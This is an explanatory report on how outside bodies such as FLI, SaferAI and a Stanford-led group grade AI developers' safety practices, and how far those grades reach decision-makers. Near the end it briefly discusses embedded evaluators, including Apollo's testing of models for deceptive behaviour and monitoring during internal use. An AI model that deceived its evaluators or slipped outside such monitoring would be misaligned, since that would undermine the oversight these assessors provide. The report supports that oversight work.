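# How safety assessments of AI developers reach and influence decision-makers

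## What is a safety assessment of an AI developer, and whose decisions is it meant to change?

In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on how they manage the risks of their systems, and none did better than a C+. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, came first with that grade. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The grades appeared in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Other nonprofits, university groups and one person working without funding have published similar comparisons since 2023. They hope to change what executives, investors, job-seekers and governments decide. It is hard to tell how far they succeed, partly because a report can get a lot of attention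 without changing anything.

### What the graders look at

A developer assessment is a published comparison, made by an outside body (the assessor), of how several AI companies manage risk. The companies are mostly frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Assessors choose where that level begins. For the 2026 edition, FLI started from the rankings of 11 April 2026 on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It then checked whether each company was still investing in new frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence.

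The companies themselves write much of what assessors read. The most important of these documents is the safety framework, which sets out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. For example, a company might commit to holding back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while the other four companies had none.

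An indicator is one item on which an assessor scores a company, such as whether it publishes a whistleblowing policy. A domain is a group of related indicators that gets its own grade. The 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method, which is common in the social sciences and rare in AI. An index adds up many small, checkable items to measure something too complex to observe directly. The United Nations ranks countries this way in its Human Development Index.

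A developer assessment examines the organisation, such as who can stop a release, what the company tests before launch, and whether an employee can raise an alarm. In a test of a model's behaviour, researchers give the model tasks and record what it does. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a December 2026 test that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents and ranked open models last. Such a result describes a particular model and may no longer apply when the company replaces it. The two kinds of evaluation overlap a little, since four of the nine indicators in FLI's current harms domain are scores on model benchmarks.

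Even careful readers can confuse an assessment of a company's safety procedures with a test of its models. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported on the first ratings from the French nonprofit SaferAI and had to correct the article the same day because it misstated how SaferAI had graded the companies. SaferAI's researchers had assessed the companies' procedures for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, but had not attacked any models themselves.

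An auditor with inside access works by agreement with the company and can read internal documents, question staff or examine systems before release. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel had only public material and whatever five of the nine companies chose to write in answer to a survey. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It does not grade what companies spend on protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), because companies rarely disclose it. The advantage of working from outside is that the assessor needs nobody's permission, so FLI could grade Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI even though they did not answer the survey.

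eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly concludes that, for a business choosing a supplier, the scores do not certify that a model is safe in use and are more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

### The assessors

Four assessors matter most for what follows. FLI collects the evidence, and its panel does the grading. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, mainly by examining their safety frameworks. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings existed "to fill a hole" while governments did not do assessments themselves. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

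The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a group led by Stanford University researchers, covers how much developers disclose about their models, including the data and labour used to build them and how people use them. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch on his own. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated, and asked readers to help find it an institutional home. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the site, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

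| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Stanford-led group publishes its first transparency index, covering ten developers; a Cambridge group also assesses companies' safety policies that year |
| April 2024 | Stein-Perlman launches AI Lab Watch |
| May 2024 | Second edition of the transparency index |
| October 2024 | SaferAI publishes its first ratings, covering six companies |
| November 2024 | First FLI index, covering six companies |
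| July 2025 | Second FLI index; new SaferAI ratings |
| September 2025 | Last update of AI Lab Watch |
| December 2025 | Third FLI index |
| July 2026 | Fourth FLI index, covering nine companies; SaferAI updates its ratings |

The July 2026 index was still the newest edition on the Future of Life Institute's home page at the start of December.

These bodies borrow from one another. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. For existential safety, FLI builds on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research. So when two assessors agree that a company is weak, it may be partly because they used the same indicators or evidence.

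### Whose decisions

FLI says it wants to help policymakers and the public tell genuine safety measures from "empty commitments". Bommasani and colleagues address their recommendations to developers, policymakers and deployers, the companies that build on or resell other firms' models. Investors and job-seekers are less prominent in these statements of purpose, but they are also relevant audiences because a frontier developer depends on investors for capital and on job-seekers for scarce skills.

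An executive could decide to publish the company's whistleblowing policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had done by mid-2026. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that some companies stay silent on certain matters only because nobody there has considered whether to discuss them publicly. If they are right, a less senior employee on a responsible-AI team could take an indicator and the published argument for it, and add the item to the company's internal tracking, without relying on embarrassment to bring about change.

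An investor could make the publication of a safety framework a condition of joining a funding round. This is mostly hypothetical so far, and investors may even discourage disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that investors could in theory penalise a developer for revealing more about its model's risks than its rivals do. An engineer with offers from two companies could turn down the one with the worse record on letting employees speak. The 2026 panel, for example, marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

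A lawmaker could use an assessment to decide which disclosures to require and how to word the requirement. For example, in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position on the EU's AI Act that would require developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The Stanford-led researchers suggested that lawmakers might find this too vague and use the more precise definition in the index. A regulator with a small staff could use the scores to decide which company to examine first.

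### From a grade to a lower risk

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an assessor expects its work to alter behaviour. FLI puts its own in a sentence: competition may reward profit over safety, so the index makes practices "visible and comparable", and this creates reputational pressure to meet higher standards. Several separate events have to happen for that to work. Take a company that has no public whistleblowing policy:

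1. **Assessed.** An assessor gives the company a low score on that indicator.
2. **Noticed.** Someone with a say in the matter, perhaps the company's chief lawyer, comes across the score.
3. **Understood.** She grasps that the score concerns the missing policy and not the number of complaints from staff.
4. **Used.** She brings the score to a meeting as an argument for publishing one.
5. **Decision changed.** The company resolves to publish a policy that it would otherwise not have published.
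6. **Practice changed.** Employees can in fact report a concern through the new channel without suffering for it.
7. **Risk reduced.** An engineer reports a dangerous flaw, and the company repairs it before anyone comes to harm.

Each step can fail even when all the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps after the first has a 70% chance of following from the one before. The chance that a score leads to lower risk is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely differ from step to step. But a chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole, so proof that an early step happened is only weak evidence that risk fell.

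There is plenty of evidence that safety assessments get noticed. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition of its assessment. This coverage shows that editors, and perhaps their readers, noticed the assessment, but not that anyone at a frontier developer understood the grades. Some may have misunderstood them. Bommasani and colleagues expected readers to mistake their transparency index for a measure of responsibility. Under their rules, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wage disclosure, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not. An investor who took a high score as a sign of decent conduct would have used the index but misunderstood it.

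A company can also get credit for changing a written policy while its staff work much as before. In 2026, FLI's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

This report distinguishes uptake from influence. Uptake is evidence that a decision-maker read, cited or used an assessment, whether or not it changed the decision. It leaves traces such as a citation in a bill, a reply to a survey or a remark in an interview. Influence is the difference between what a decision-maker did and what they would have done without the assessment. Nobody can observe influence directly, because the decision without the assessment never happened.

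When the July 2026 grades came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). He took the fact that more than half of them had answered it as a sign that they care. Tegmark has an obvious interest in thinking so, and even if he is right, a discussion can end with the company doing what it had already planned. The survey replies are even weaker evidence of influence, because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company has a reason to reply even if it means to change nothing. A company can also engage with an assessment while rejecting its verdict. Mistral did not answer the survey but did respond to the grades, telling Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own.

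Meta's case looks more like influence, because it rose from sixth place to fourth between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions and FLI credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks in the same period, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta might therefore have done the same work without being graded.

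The public record can also understate an assessment's influence, and may show almost no trace of it. A legislative aide may copy a definition from an index without citing it, or a company may fix a weakness before publication because it knows it will be graded. Assessors sometimes give companies the chance to do this. The Stanford-led group showed all ten developers their scores before releasing the 2023 index, and eight contested some of them.

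## How are the grades produced?

The Stanford-led group shows companies their draft scores, but the published methods of FLI and SaferAI don't include this step. The assessors also differ in how they choose indicators, what they accept as evidence, who does the scoring and how they combine many small judgements into one result. A company can therefore score badly with one assessor and well with another for the same practices.

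### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute chooses its own indicators. For July 2026 it kept the 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on how a company responds to serious safety incidents and one on military use of its models. Some indicators concern demanding practices, such as running human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause real harm. No company had run these trials for the models in the index. Others concern public positions, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

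FLI's staff then gather the evidence. For this edition they collected material up to 3 June 2026, using the companies' own documents where possible, such as policies, research papers and model cards (the technical reports that accompany a new model). They also used benchmark results, interviews with executives and news reports, since journalists sometimes uncover practices that a company has not disclosed. On 20 April they e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey. Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, the company's internal use of its own models, and its safety teams and practices. FLI now also asks companies to describe any financial or governance ties to the outside evaluators they name. It published the answers in full.

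The reviewers receive this evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet explains what the indicators cover and why they matter, and sets out the facts about each company. It also summarises the relevant Chinese rules, because FLI did not want reviewers to judge every company by American practice. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often work under government standards and draft laws. The sheets list related provisions of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois only as background.

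Seven reviewers graded the companies. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, and one, Sneha Revanur, founded the youth advocacy group Encode. FLI assigned them domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. In each assigned domain, a reviewer gave every company a letter from A to F against an absolute standard, so all the companies could get an A or all could fail.

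The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, especially when a company has published very little. For instance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation either.

FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the total. It keeps the individual grades confidential. A company that disagrees with its grade can write to an FLI e-mail address for feedback and corrections, but its main chance to affect the result is the survey, which comes before grading.

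The table has the July 2026 results, with the number of indicators in each domain in brackets.

| Company | Grade | Score | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
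| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All six domains count equally, although some have many more indicators than others. On average, an indicator therefore makes up about 4% of the total in a domain with four indicators (1/24), but less than 2% in information sharing, which has ten (1/60).

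The choice of domains also affects the grades. FLI notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address a company's strategy for existential risk. FLI grades this strategy because it considers such planning urgent, and this lowers the top companies' grades. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-.

### How OpenAI lost a letter over 0.03 points

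FLI converts between letters and numbers with the scale that American universities use. An A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Each number is the lowest score that earns the letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

The Future of Life Institute's letter grades can hide how much a company's score has changed. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which was enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C. Alibaba Cloud's score fell further, from 0.98 to 0.87, but its grade stayed at D-.

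The July report grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the score table but as a C+ in the text that introduces the results. The C is correct under FLI's grade boundaries, and the table also marks OpenAI as having fallen since December.

A difference of 0.03 is tiny for a score calculated this way. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain. If one of them grades OpenAI a full letter lower in a single domain, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the total by about 0.04. One reviewer's change of mind or a change in the panel could therefore account for the whole drop. Two of the eight reviewers from December did not take part in July, and one new reviewer joined.

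Readers who try to check a total from the domain letters will get a different number. For Anthropic the sum is:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

FLI's figure is 2.66. It differs from the reader's result because FLI averages the exact domain scores, while the reader has only the letter grades, which FLI has rounded down. For example, a domain score of 2.9 appears in the table as a B- and counts as 2.7 in the reader's calculation.

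Rounding to letter grades loses the most information at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. If one reviewer gives a company a D and two others give it an F, the average is 0.33. The company gets an F for the domain, but the 0.33 still counts towards its overall score. This is how Mistral, with five Fs and a D-, can score 0.33 overall when its letter grades average 0.12.

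Rounding can reverse the order of two companies. The domain letters put Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57), but the exact scores put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87. Similarly, FLI names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+ in that domain.

### Percentages for safety frameworks

SaferAI's researchers score only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and had done so. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the companies published. The researchers narrowed the evidence because a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company tried once. They also worried that large companies would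 get credit just for publishing more.

The drawback is that a company gets no credit for good practices it leaves out of its framework and can get full credit for a promise it later breaks.

The 65 criteria come from earlier work led by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds out what could go wrong, including risks that nobody has thought of yet.
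- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model is getting too dangerous.
- **Risk treatment:** what the company will do to reduce the risk, such as protecting model weights from thieves or blocking harmful requests.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

These dimensions are the four indicators that FLI borrows for its safety frameworks domain.

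One criterion is whether the company defines its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk it covers. It could state this as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or as economic damage for cyberattacks. A description of a scenario it considers unacceptable would also count. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. They tended to use words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

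A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends, partly because the researchers wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. They also gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", since a company that only promises to consider something has not committed to doing it.

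One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), and the team made changes until little disagreement remained. Within a dimension, the criteria the team considered more important carry more weight, but the four dimensions count equally towards the total. Stelling and colleagues do not mention giving companies a chance to reply, but they published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, so a company can see what to dispute or fix.

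| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
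| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores are from before July 2026, when SaferAI updated its ratings, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's row is for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, and the company released version 3 in February 2026.

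Anthropic's score of 34% is a weighted average of how fully its framework covers practices that older industries took decades to develop, not the share of its risks that are under control. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Small differences in the table can result from wording. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind partly because it commits more explicitly to working out how a catastrophe could unfold, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third.

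Nearly all the companies share some of the gaps. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The peer ceiling in the last row is an estimate of how well a company could do just by copying its competitors. The researchers took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores as if they belonged to one company. Suppose there were only two criteria, with equal weight. One company scores 75% and 10%, an average of 42.5%. Another scores 25% and 50%, an average of 37.5%. A third company that copied the best provision for each criterion would score 75% and 50%, an average of 62.5%.

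With the real criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but few companies have adopted them. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, which suggests that the industry has not yet worked out how to analyze risk well.

Stelling and colleagues give a lower overall ceiling, 51%, in their summary. The difference comes entirely from risk analysis, where the summary has a ceiling of 28% instead of 39%. The 28% is probably a mistake, because it equals OpenAI's own score for risk analysis and would be right only if no other company had beaten OpenAI on any of the risk analysis criteria.

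### Points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led group (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler calculation. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company discloses, with one point for every yes and no weighting. Of the questions, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

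The team rewrote most of the list for this third edition. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 are completely new. Outside researchers and the index's advisory board reviewed the list before the scoring began. Some changes made points harder to earn. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training.

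The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives examples of how indicators are scored. One indicator concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites for training. To earn the point, a company must disclose its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. The scorers noted that Anthropic's crawler is called ClaudeBot and that the company explains how it respects opt-out instructions. Anthropic got zero on the next indicator, which concerns the use of data from a company's own products in training.

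A company can sometimes earn a point without having the information. If it trained a model in another firm's data centre and does not know how much energy this took, it gets the point for saying so and naming the firm that does know. Wan and colleagues added this rule partly because of their discussions with companies.

The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on their own practices. Seven agreed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had four weeks to do it, with up to two more on request. The researchers used public documents to write reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

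For these six companies, the researchers also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to search the same kinds of sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed, and for an average of eight, it missed information they had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers still had to check everything.

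Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

The team then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, including those that had not written a report, and gave them a week for a first response. Many exchanged e-mails and held meetings with the researchers. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

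This raised the average score substantially, from about 31 to about 41. It also makes the result depend on how much effort a company puts in. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. Rewarding a company for explaining itself makes sense because the index measures disclosure, but a low score may mean only that nobody at the company took the time to do so.

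IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. The best-known developers (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers, all sell mainly to businesses.

### Promises to the White House

An assessor can also base its indicators on what the companies have promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The study shares two authors with the transparency index and uses a similar method, but it was done only once.

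The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment. Deciding what counted as a yes was often difficult because the White House had used vague language. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". The researchers gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

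The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or analysis by outsiders. They searched the companies' documents by hand and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. If they found no evidence that a company had kept part of a promise, they scored that part as zero, even though the company might have kept it in private. With one exception, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make promises in public should also show in public that they have kept them.

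Two authors independently scored each company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 75.6% of them, well below the agreement rate for the transparency index, and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. All the authors then settled the disputed scores together. They don't mention giving companies a chance to comment, but they published a justification and references for every score.

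The score is the percentage of the 30 indicators that a company satisfied:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Nine others, including IBM and Nvidia | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average was 53%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had less than six months to publish anything before the cut-off.

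OpenAI's 83.3% looks very different from its C from FLI and its 33% from SaferAI, partly because the standard here is lower. The researchers gave points for constructive steps that met what they considered a minimum standard, whereas SaferAI compared companies with the nuclear industry. Some points were easy to get. For example, all 16 companies satisfied the indicator on joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government.

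Some companies got points for measures that did not apply to them. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them was 92.2%, but half of the companies got these points because they did not make models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (One part of the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) Eleven companies got zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two of the three points. Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, since details could help a thief. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

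Using only companies' own publications matters most where a company's conduct is in dispute. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American child-protection organisations. Encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit steps in the right direction even if the company also did things that contradicted them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also had news reports, gave Meta a D- for current harms, and one cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

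## How far can the grades be trusted?

The grades are good enough to separate the strongest companies from the weakest, and to show whether a company has published a particular policy. They are much less reliable for the companies in the middle. They also do not measure how dangerous a company's models are, so a company with a C+ may pose more risk than one with an F.

### Do the assessors agree?

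SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both published new results on 17 July 2025. Five companies appeared in both, so readers can check whether the two assessors ranked them in the same order.

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | FLI score | FLI rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | 2.64 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.10 | 2 | 0 |
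| Meta | 22% | 3 | 1.06 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | 1.23 | 4 | 1 |

(The paper by Stelling and colleagues has slightly lower scores for three of the companies, but the order is the same.)

A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences in the last column add up to 6, and n is the number of companies:

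ρ = 1 - (6 × 6) / (n × (n² - 1)) = 1 - 36 / (5 × 24) = 0.70

Five companies are too few to prove much, even though the agreement looks fairly strong. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 would match SaferAI's order at least as well as FLI's does, so an assessor who ranked them at random would have a 12% chance of agreeing this closely. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the grades. If FLI had given Meta 0.18 points more, Meta would have overtaken xAI and the correlation would have been 0.90.

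The two assessments were not independent either, because FLI imported SaferAI's analysis into its safety frameworks domain. That overlap does not explain the agreement, since FLI ranks the five companies in the same order without that domain. A bigger concern is that both assessors read many of the same public documents. If a company's documents are misleading, they will probably mislead both.

SaferAI and FLI disagree about Meta because SaferAI scored only the companies' written safety frameworks, and Meta's had improved a lot. In October 2024 Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score from SaferAI, but by July 2025 Meta was ahead. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor. FLI looked at more of that work and graded Google DeepMind above Meta in five domains and level with it in the sixth, safety frameworks. FLI's ranking is therefore the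 better guide to the companies as a whole, and SaferAI's to their written commitments.

FLI's own ranking has been fairly stable. Seven companies appeared in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions. The same three were at the top each time, and the rank correlation between the two editions was 0.89. Four of the six reviewers from 2025 also graded in 2026, so some of this stability comes from asking the same people. Outsiders cannot check how closely the reviewers agree, because FLI does not release their individual grades.

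### What outsiders cannot see

A company can get a low grade because it does little about a risk or because it discloses little of what it does. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling these apart. Suppose one company tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon but keeps the results secret, while another never runs the tests. An outside grader sees no results from either and may grade them the same. An investor who can question a company in private should treat a low grade as a reason to ask whether the company does more than it has published.

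Chinese companies are especially hard to grade from outside. In 2025 FLI described its method as "rather Western-centric", because it rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. Language barriers may also have affected how FLI handled non-English sources. The 2026 reviewers had more information about Chinese rules, but FLI says that the ratings of Z.ai (D-), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

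Graders can also be too generous when a company publishes a detailed safety document with weak reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), which had seen some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

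In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That same month, FLI had ranked Anthropic first and given it a C+ for risk assessment. METR had a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data, none of which FLI's reviewers could use.

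METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning in this detail only because Anthropic had written it down and let METR examine it. A company that publishes no risk report avoids such criticism, so counting bad findings is not a fair way to compare companies.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work in a company's offices and can see unpublished material. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) on the grounds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. Graders who read public documents learn about these things only if the company describes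 them.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

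OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the four, Transluce and Apollo have described their terms in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

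| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
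| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether this affected its conclusions |

These terms are better than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviewed and approved what outside assessors published, and its sample contract treated even its own terms as confidential. Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could have blocked a METR review entirely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic did not use this power or remove anything, and that its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

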